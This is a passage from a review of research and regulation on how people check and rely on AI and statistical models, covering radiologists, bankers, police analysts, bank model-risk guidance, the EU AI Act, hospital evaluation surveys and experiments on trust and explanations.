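Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina also watched Urbanside's radiologists work with tools that the hospital had already installed. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork in 2019, with more than 500 hours of observation, 40 radiologists and over 1,000 diagnoses. The chest department had a tool that marked possible lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on CT scans. The breast department had one that marked possible cancers on mammograms, and the paediatric department had one that estimated bone age.

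All three tools were neural networks with good published results, and none explained its outputs. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's output, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw. Attitudes to AI were similarly positive across the departments, but only the lung specialists regularly took the outputs into account in their final diagnoses.

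Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call "AI interrogation practices", the steps by which experts relate a tool's claim to their own knowledge. A lung specialist who saw an unexpected circle on a scan would zoom in on the spot and scroll through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. The specialist then changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and shape, and looked at earlier scans to see whether it had changed. Finally, the specialist accepted the tool's result, rejected it or combined it with their original opinion. One doctor checked three circles, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

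The doctors never learned why the neural network had marked a spot, but they could check whether the spot looked like a nodule. This is explicit verification of a single output. It works only on what the tool marks, so it cannot reveal a nodule that both the doctor and the tool miss. One specialist felt "very comfortable" reporting a clear scan when the tool had also found nothing. That comfort depended on trust in the tool, and it was justified only if the tool tended to catch the nodules that doctors miss.

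The breast radiologists had less opportunity to check. Each read over 100 cases a day and spent less than three minutes per case. They mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them, because years of experience had taught them that the tool often marked harmless tissue. Few people who go for screening have cancer, so even a good tool will produce many false alarms. The absence of a mark was no more useful. A radiologist who saw something worrying would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

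The radiologists based their low opinion of the tool on something like an incomplete track record. They could quickly recognise a false alarm, but if they dismissed a real cancer that the tool had marked, they might never hear about it. For the same reason, Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether ignoring the tool had helped or harmed patients.

Radiologists in the paediatric department had little to check the tool's answers against except a textbook with one picture for each year of age, which they compared with an X-ray of the child's hand. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which nobody could check against pictures a year apart. When one doctor judged a child to be 8 or 9 and the tool's answer was nearly 10, she looked at the same X-ray and textbook again and kept her first opinion. Software existed that could have highlighted the parts of the hand that most affected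 the tool's answer, but Urbanside had not installed it.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors affect whether experts examine a tool's results: how far the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have and how much other evidence they can consult. The comparison cannot separate these factors because all three differed between the groups. The lung specialists had rich images and valued the tool's help, while the breast radiologists had less time, flatter images and a tool they considered a nuisance.

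All three tools in the study had good published results, but two departments still made little use of the tools. This counts against the common assumption, which a leader of AI research at Urbanside expressed to the researchers, that a tool needs no explanation if users can see that it performs well.

### Researchers checking generative AI

The tools at Urbanside could only classify or mark images, and US rules did not allow them to learn once they were in use. Generative AI writes fluent answers to almost any question, which changes what users have to check. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), Gautam, Choi and colleagues asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they looked for papers, summarised them and developed research questions. The participants used a chatbot or similar tool of their choice, Research Rabbit, which finds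 papers through citations, and Elicit, which summarises papers using a language model. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

Eight of the 15 researchers repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. One read each abstract first to check that the tool had not invented something or taken it out of context. Another described a citation that was real but unrelated to the subject. Checking that a paper exists would not catch this, so the researcher has to read at least part of it.

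Participants also relied on reputation. One was more willing to trust a paper if she knew its authors as important figures in her field. This is quick and often sensible, but it helps a researcher judge the paper rather than the AI's summary of it. Newcomers are also least able to do this because they don't yet know the names. One professor worried that students would not be able to tell when the information applied.

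Ten participants kept AI to tasks where a mistake would matter little, such as getting a general overview of a topic. Eleven found that trust did not last and that they had to check again each time. Checking is reasonable when a tool's mistakes look just like its correct answers, but it uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, as it did at Urbanside, where radiologists spent longer even on simple cases.

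Like the lung specialists, the participants had the evidence, in this case the papers, and knew how to read it. But they were also talking to an observer, had no deadline, and were mostly dealing with fields close to their own. People probably check less when they are alone and in a hurry, so the study is better evidence of how researchers can check AI than of how often they do.

### Division of labour in a bank and a police force

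In the hospital, the person who saw the tool's result also made the diagnosis, but many organisations give these tasks to different people. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), Anthony spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank that used software to analyse financial data. Anthony found that all four groups had ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy, and that people could do this without understanding the software's calculations.

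In some groups, junior bankers gathered the material and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both juniors and seniors in these groups routinely took the algorithms for granted. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors commented on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in those groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis.

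The bank's tools were not necessarily opaque in the way a neural network is, since some of the bankers understood them. The ignorance in the first kind of group seems to have come from how the bank organised the work. Anthony found that it affected the bankers' analyses and limited how much expertise the juniors developed, with consequences for their careers. This could also become a problem for verification, because juniors who never learn to interpret analyses may later be the seniors who check them.

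In 2013 the Dutch police introduced software that predicts where and when crime is likely, and nearly every police station in the country came to use it. Intelligence officers explained the predictions to the police managers who acted on them. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg and colleagues, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork with these officers. They began as messengers who passed the predictions on, then became interpreters, and finally curators who chose what the managers would see. Because they could not find out how the model had arrived at its predictions, the officers eventually replaced the predictions with their own judgement.

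An earlier paper, *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, describes how these officers came to steer police action, although their original job was only to support it. Their changes may have been improvements, since an intelligence officer may know things about a neighbourhood that are not in the data. But they make the system very hard to evaluate. If burglaries fall after the police patrol the areas an officer recommends, the cause may be the model, the officer or neither. A police chief who trusts the algorithm because of these results could be relying on the judgement of the staff who overruled it.

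### Explanations as a way to win over colleagues

Passi and Jackson saw a familiar-looking list of features persuade business analysts to agree to a pilot. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 other companies, most of them data scientists. The interviews suggest that data scientists often use explanations to persuade people in this way. The paper describes three roles: builders make the model, "breakers" such as doctors, business analysts and auditors look for faults in it, and consumers use its outputs.

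Nearly all the interviewees mentioned the need to trust a model, and many said that persuading other people to trust it often came first. At one bank, data scientists and compliance staff reviewed a model's features together before it was built, which made approval easier. Another data scientist in finance said that gaining the trust of internal auditors had given the team more freedom to choose its models and led to less monitoring.

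That freedom is worrying if the auditors have mainly learned to trust the team. The explanations could also be unreliable. The same data scientist had used LIME, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a single decision, and got very different answers from one run to the next. SHAP was more consistent, but not consistent enough for the data scientist. Some interviewees implied that including an explanation reassured people simply because it was a sign of diligence. One described colleagues who built on each other's confidence until there were "assumptions on top of assumptions".

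Other uses of explanation were closer to a real test. Builders and breakers together wrote cases for which everyone knew what the model should do, then checked whether it did. One consultant found the most important features rather banal and learned more from the fifth or sixth.

Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and asked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate models' results to others. The sample therefore provides little evidence about companies where nobody asks for explanations. Most of the interviewees also build models, and a builder may see a colleague's trust as a success whether or not that trust is justified.

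### Where the studies agree and conflict

In all of these studies, what people did after a good test score or a reassuring check still depended on their time, their other evidence and their colleagues. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because two of them come from the same hospital in the same year and share their authors. None of the studies measured whether decisions became more accurate. The lung specialists valued their tool highly and used it carefully, but nobody counted how many cancers it helped them find or how many unnecessary scans it caused.

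The studies seem to conflict over whether people need to understand a tool to check its results. In Anthony's bank, groups that did not understand their software produced different analyses and trained their juniors less well. At Urbanside, the lung specialists did not know how their tool worked but could still check what it marked, probably because they had the scan itself as a second source of evidence and years of training in reading it. A banker who sees only the finished figures may have no way to notice a bad assumption except by knowing how the software works.

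The studies also differ on whether trust should come before testing. Urbanside's managers tested first and were disappointed, while the developers Winter and Carusi studied built up trust so that they could test at all. The two approaches are compatible if early trust only gets a model into a test and does not affect how anyone scores it. That is hard to arrange when the people who trust the model also decide the ground truth. Specialists who did not work on the tool could instead label the test cases without seeing its outputs.

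The findings that are hardest to reconcile concern people who overrule a model. Lebovitz and colleagues consider it good practice for a radiologist to examine a result and reject it, whereas the Dutch study describes officers who replaced predictions because they could not make sense of them. An intelligence officer cannot inspect a predicted burglary the way a radiologist can inspect a spot on a scan, because the burglary has not happened yet. In either case, an organisation could find out whether its staff were right to overrule the model by recording the model's output, the person's decision and what happened afterwards.

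## What regulators require and what surveys say is done

In 2011, US bank regulators told banks to track when staff overrule a model, why they do it, and whether their decisions turn out better than the model's outputs. If staff overrule a model often, or usually improve on it, the model probably needs rebuilding. This advice appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, wrote with the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7.

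### The 2011 standard for banks

Under SR 11-7, a bank had to validate a model by evaluating its "conceptual soundness", monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, reviewers ask why the developers chose the method and inputs, whether the data represent the bank's own customers, and whether another approach would have worked better. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes a lot, which would suggest that the model is unstable.

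The regulators recommended comparing a model with outcomes by back-testing, which means checking its forecasts against real results from a period the developers had not used. They called held-out tests important but said they could not replace back-testing. AutoServe's loan model, which its makers had only cross-validated, would not have met the standard. The regulators also warned that a single test is rarely enough. A model with a good AUC, for instance, can still be poorly calibrated.

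The main principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the full text, lists what such people need: incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it is judged valid.

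A model's users also challenge it, but the regulators did not want banks to rely on those challenges. Users tend to complain about results that hurt their own performance figures and let favourable errors pass. They may also conclude that a model is safe because business is going well. The analysts at DeltaTribe had a different reason to question their model less, since its feature list matched their own views. An independent reviewer would have been useful there too.

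SR 11-7 also called for explanations, though mainly of the method. Documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail. Published research was supposed to support the model's theory and logic. A bank can meet these expectations for a five-input formula that economists have studied for decades. It can also document how a neural network was trained, but there is usually no theory of why the trained network weighs its inputs as it does.

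### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is shorter and less demanding.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
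| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Reviewers | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | Experts with "sufficient independence" |
| Use before validation | Where validation is not feasible, with other controls | Also where there is an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Overruled outputs | Record the reasons and track the results | No advice |
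| Status | Banks should make sure their practices conform | No criticism from supervisors for failing to follow it |

The last row matters most because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. A large bank may well keep its validation department anyway, since a bad credit model costs it money.

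The agencies also changed what they want from banks whose models are hard to understand. Reviewers must still assess conceptual soundness, but they no longer have to examine a model's theory to do it. The Federal Reserve says "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. Interpretability measures include tools such as SHAP, and benchmarking means comparing a model's outputs with another model's.

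This lets a bank replace some explanation with testing, but not rely on results alone, because the comparison with outcomes remains a separate part of validation. Benchmarking is a fairly weak substitute for understanding. The OCC warned in 2011 that a close match between two models could give a bank a false sense of comfort. Two models trained on the same faulty loan records may agree because they have learned the same mistakes.

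Neither version of the guidance requires a bank to explain individual decisions, but a separate US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the main reasons for the refusal. A bank may therefore be free to use a credit model that its reviewers understand only through tests, yet still have to give each rejected applicant reasons.

Models from outside vendors are particularly difficult to check because the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. In 2011, the regulators told banks to require evidence from the vendor of how it had built and tested the product. If a bank could not see inside the model, it was to rely more on varying the inputs and on benchmarking. Banks also had to check the model against their own customers' outcomes. SR 26-2 keeps the outcome checks and calls it sound practice to understand the vendor's model, including its design and the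 data behind it. But it no longer tells banks to demand evidence from the vendor, an instruction that a small bank might have found useful in negotiations.

A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. They said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, that they planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems. A random forest that scores loan applications falls under the guidance, but a chatbot that summarises the same applications for a loan officer does not. The summaries are harder to verify, because the bank can compare an ordinary credit model's predictions with later repayments but has no such outcome to check a summary against.

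### When performance might replace explanation

Financial regulators in other countries have had to decide how much understanding to require. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed guidelines on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

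Few of the guidelines mentioned explanation directly, but most implied a need for it, because directors were expected to understand the firm's models and reviewers to judge whether a model was sound. The guidelines also required the closest scrutiny for complex models with important uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explanation therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

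The guidelines differed most on vendors' models. In the Emirates, a firm that does not fully understand such a model must not treat it as fit for purpose. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. If other countries adopted the Emirati rule, it would disqualify a lot of software. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the British financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside the firm. That figure does not show how many of them had tested the software.

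Requiring more explanation would not necessarily solve the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the usual tools may misrepresent how a model reached its output, that their explanations may change drastically after a small change in the data, and that there is no accepted way to check whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that firms may need several tools at once. That would expose some errors, but somebody would still have to decide which tool to believe when two disagree.

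The paper proposes two ways to weigh performance against explanation. The milder one is to make developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one across a range of conditions. This is sensible because the complex model may be no better. The paper cites a finding by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, a research body, that complexity does not always improve predictions.

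The bolder proposal is to allow some models that fall short of the standard for explanation if they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the firm would need safeguards, which might include human oversight, frequent tests (some by outsiders) of whether the outputs stay consistent, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if a fault appeared.

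Such a waiver is close to what the director at DeepNetwork proposed, but stricter, because it requires proof that the model is better than a simpler one. Some of the safeguards are weaker than they seem, though. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass a consistency test. A bank can withdraw a faulty lending model quickly only if it learns about the fault quickly, and borrowers may take years to default. For forecasts that far ahead, SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures, but only to supplement the full comparison with outcomes later.

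Regulators worry more about models that set a bank's capital, the cushion it must hold against losses, because an error could threaten the bank itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing opaque models only for some kinds of loan, or raising the minimum capital a bank must hold whatever its model calculates. The second option limits the damage from an error that nobody has found.

The paper also cites Dutch regulators, who noticed a related conflict between AI and international rules on credit-risk models. The rules call for results that are "plausible and intuitive", but AI can produce a result that looks wrong to an expert and later proves more accurate than a traditional estimate. Supervisors who insist on intuitive results may reject a complex model in exactly the cases where it is worth having, but without that requirement they lose one of their few quick checks for gross errors.

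### A right to explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, however well the model performs. It covers decisions that organisations base on "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines largely by their use. These include systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

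In that case, the organisation must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The quotation is from *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a page in the London law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act.

The right may be narrower than it sounds. A bank could say that a model scored the applicant's risk, that it refuses everyone above a certain score, and that no employee reviewed the case. This would describe the AI system's role quite well without explaining the score, but it is less clear whether it would cover the main elements of the decision. The Court of Justice has interpreted an older right under data-protection law as requiring more than disclosure of the algorithm, so a bank would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

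The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for buyers to interpret the outputs. Makers must also meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, so the Act requires both explanation and testing.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the main rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

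Under the amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private bank that installs a credit model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the new duties for years.

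The start date of the right to explanation is less clear. The postponement covers only part of the Act's third chapter, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in the ninth, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying them have been postponed. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act. The right therefore probably has little practical force before December 2027, at least against private firms that use existing systems.

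Some transparency duties did start in August 2026, under Article 50. They mainly require telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at something AI made. Makers of AI content generators that were already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. These notices may warn people to be careful, but they don't include an explanation or a test result.

### Performance evidence for US medical devices

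US rules for medical devices depend much more on evidence of performance. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This broadly means that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. For software that marks suspicious spots on scans, the maker usually compares its marks with expert readings or confirmed diagnoses on stored images. The FDA can clear the software even if no one can say why it marked a particular spot.

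This approach suits a tool whose answers experts can check, and it keeps useful opaque models available to patients. However, it usually relies on past images from a limited number of hospitals, and the maker normally does not have to show that patients do better when doctors use the tool. Clearance also does not show how the tool will perform at the hospital that buys it. Finding that out depends largely on hospitals running their own tests, as Urbanside did.

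### What US hospitals report

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of information technology in US hospitals, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had done so for bias, for example by checking whether false alarms were equally common among patients of different races.

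According to MedTech Dive, 79% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their electronic health records vendor, and hospitals that developed their own were more likely to test them. This is unfortunate, because a hospital that buys a model knows less about how it works and so has more need to test it.

The survey asked what share of a hospital's predictive models had been evaluated, with answers ranging from "all" to "none". Nong's figures appear to count only hospitals that answered "most" or "all", so they do not show that the other 39% of hospitals with predictive models never test them for accuracy. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, another analysis of hospital survey data, also counts only those answers. The choice of which answers to count makes a large difference, as the survey's results for 2023 and 2024 show. The percentages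 are of hospitals that use predictive models.

| Evaluation on local data | At least a few models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals that already tested some of their models seem to have started testing more of them, while the share that tested any hardly changed. The survey included 1,587 hospitals that used models in 2024, so the rise from 63% to 71% is unlikely to be due to chance.

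In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about evaluation for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who said that none of their models had been evaluated. For bias, 21% did not know. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether the models have been tested, the doctors who use them probably do not know either.

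The averages also hide a wide gap between hospitals. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group said that most or all of their models had been evaluated for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figure for independent hospitals was slightly lower than in 2023. Larger groups can afford specialists, and one team can test a model for many hospitals at once.

But that also makes the figure for groups harder to interpret. The question accepted tests on data "from your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes based on a test at another hospital in its group. If a group tests a model in a large city hospital and then installs it in a small rural one with older patients, both can report a local evaluation. For the rural hospital, that test is more like the vendor's evidence than a check on its own patients.

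The testing that hospitals report falls well short of what bank regulators wanted in 2011. SR 11-7 called for every model to be validated, but in 2024 about three in ten hospitals could not say that they had evaluated most of their models for accuracy, and about four in ten could not say that they were monitoring most of them after introduction. The bank guidance never applied to hospitals. Nobody has published comparable figures for banks, so the comparison does not show that banks do better.

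The true shortfall may be larger. About half of the hospitals that received the 2024 survey did not return it, and those that did little testing may have been less willing to answer. The researchers adjusted for size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for how carefully a hospital checks its software. Respondents also had a reason to overstate their employer's testing, and they were not asked for the test results.

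The survey question was also loose. It gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy but set no minimum number of patients and no standard for the ground truth. A hospital that once compared a model with 50 patient records could give the same answer as one that ran it silently for six months. The survey also had no question about who carried out the evaluation. A special committee was among those accountable for it in 66% of hospitals, and department heads were in 60%. Some of those heads presumably also use the models.

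The survey also did not cover what hospitals did with the results of their evaluations. A hospital that kept using tools after disappointing local tests, as Urbanside did, could truthfully report that it had evaluated all its models for accuracy.

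## Experiments on what makes people rely on a model

Unlike surveys, which can show how many hospitals test their models, experiments can show how a test result changes the way doctors use them. Researchers show people the same model's outputs, randomly assign them different accuracy figures or explanations, and count how often each group follows the model.

### Trust and correct reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, and reliance is the choice to act on its output. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots, takes this distinction from older research on machines in the workplace. The two do not always match. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

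An organisation needs what researchers usually call "appropriate reliance", which means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time relies on it heavily but catches none of its mistakes.

Many experiments measure trust with a questionnaire, but the scores are a poor guide to whether people rely on a model correctly. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explained an AI's advice in conversation. Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its answer. Switching helped them when their first answer was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy when the person and the AI had initially disagreed.

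In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", one participant explained. The director at DeepNetwork wanted implicit trust together with explicit verification, but participants who trusted the AI more tended to verify less. The correlations do not show that trust reduced checking, since cautious people may trust less and check more. An organisation can also assign the checking to someone other than the person who trusts the AI.

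### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the main experiments on whether performance creates trust. The researchers recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read information about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, the participant saw a model's answer and could switch to it.

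The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on held-out data. The team had built four models that really had those scores, and used 40 dates on which all four gave the same answers, so every participant saw identical predictions.

People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure at all. Halfway through, participants were told how many dates they and the model had got right, which for the model was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

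Two further experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. In the first, which had 757 new participants, some people saw the model get only 55% right. Those who had read that its accuracy was 90% then followed it about as often as those who had read 60%. When the model got everything right, people who had read the higher figure still followed it more often. In the last experiment, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% right and then received identical predictions for the second half. The model's observed performance affected how often they followed it, whichever accuracy figure they had read.

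This behaviour was mostly sensible. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of sets of 20 predictions, so an observed accuracy of 80% is a weak reason to discard the stated figure. It will get 11 or fewer right in less than one set in 10,000, so people who saw 55% had good reason to stop believing the stated 90%.

Participants also seem to have compared the model's score with their own. They tended to trust it more if it had done better than they had, unless its accuracy was far below the stated figure. Overstating a model's accuracy may therefore make people trust it less than they would have based on its performance alone.

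People can misread accuracy figures too. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which any stated accuracy, even 50%, raised trust in the machine's predictions. Restating the 50% as a frequency removed nearly all of the effect. Stated accuracies of 60% or 70% did not raise trust among the speed-dating participants, so the effect may depend on the task or the wording.

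### Seeing a model make mistakes

People sometimes abandon a model after seeing its results, even when it does better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), using five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted business students' performance as a class percentile. Before the main task, some practised on 15 students, some saw a statistical model's results, some did both and some did neither. They all then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

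Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true in all four studies that made the comparison, including two in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and made errors almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Participants consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly did not lose confidence in people after seeing human mistakes.

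The model's mistakes were large, though. In the first study, it missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and its forecasts earned the one-dollar bonus for fewer than two students in ten. Participants had read that "thoughtful analysts" had built it and may have expected much better, so some loss of confidence was reasonable. Their bets are harder to defend, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants 40 cents more on average than their own.

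Later research suggests that the aversion is limited to certain conditions. The same three researchers report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. According to Yin and colleagues, Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. People predicting the popularity of songs, among other things, trusted advice more if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Similarly, participants in the 2015 studies seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

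How a model's track record is presented may also matter. The speed-dating participants saw only the model's total score, while the would-be admissions officers saw every miss. Nobody compared the two formats within either set of experiments, but organisations face the same choice when they decide whether to send staff a monthly accuracy figure or a list of errors.

Looking for a model's errors can lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system reported less trust in it than people who did not, whether or not its accuracy changed. Employees who regularly correct a model may therefore rate it lower than its accuracy warrants.

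### Whether explanations improve decisions

The best-known evidence against relying on transparency comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), which inspired the design of the speed-dating experiments before it was published. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how the model weighed the facts, while others saw only its estimate.

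People found it easier to work out what a model would predict when it used few facts. But neither the model's simplicity nor being able to see its workings made them more willing to follow it. People who could see the workings were also worse at noticing when the model made a serious mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, studied people working with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kraft and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations help only when the AI outperforms people working alone. That makes sense if explanations mainly increase deference, because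 deferring to a more accurate AI raises people's scores even if they cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured separately how explanations affected people's acceptance of correct advice and their rejection of wrong advice. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

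How much explanations help depends on how accurate the AI is. If people accepted and rejected advice at these rates, explanations would raise the share of appropriate decisions from 64% to 67% with an AI that was right 80% of the time, but lower it from 46% to 45% with one that was right 20% of the time. A company that measured only the overall share could think its staff were judging advice better when they were just accepting more of it.

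Explanations do seem to raise reported trust, though not always. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. In a small experiment on loan approvals, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) found that average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with explanations that users could question. The experiment had only 15 participants for four kinds of explanation, so the size of the increase is unreliable. It is still worrying that participants were more accepting of a deliberately flawed model, which was right about 65% of the time, if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning.

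The type of explanation also affects how much people rely on a model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with those that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. This offers some support for the proposal by Günther and colleagues that a bank should state the range within which its advice holds. The experimenters measured reliance from people's behaviour because self-reported trust is open to bias and misinterpretation. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

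### Explanation as an aid to verification

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the answer is correct, so showing how the AI reasoned is not enough.

The argument is that an explanation helps only if it looks different to the user when the answer is wrong, since an AI can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Users can see a difference only if they can compare the explanation with something they already know or can see for themselves, and this saves effort only if the comparison is easier than doing the whole task unaided.

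Fok and Weld think that, for most decisions, an explanation does not let people check whether an AI's answer is right, so better explanation software would not solve the problem. For example, if a credit model predicts that an applicant will default and lists her low savings as the main reason, the loan officer can confirm that her savings are low, but this does not establish that she will default. By contrast, if an AI reports that a contract allows early termination and cites a clause on page 14, a lawyer can read the clause and find out whether the AI is right.

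This would explain why Urbanside's lung radiologists could use an unexplained tool well. A circle on a scan showed them where to look, and they could judge the spot for themselves. It also fits *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI answered quiz questions together. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between human and AI answers by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

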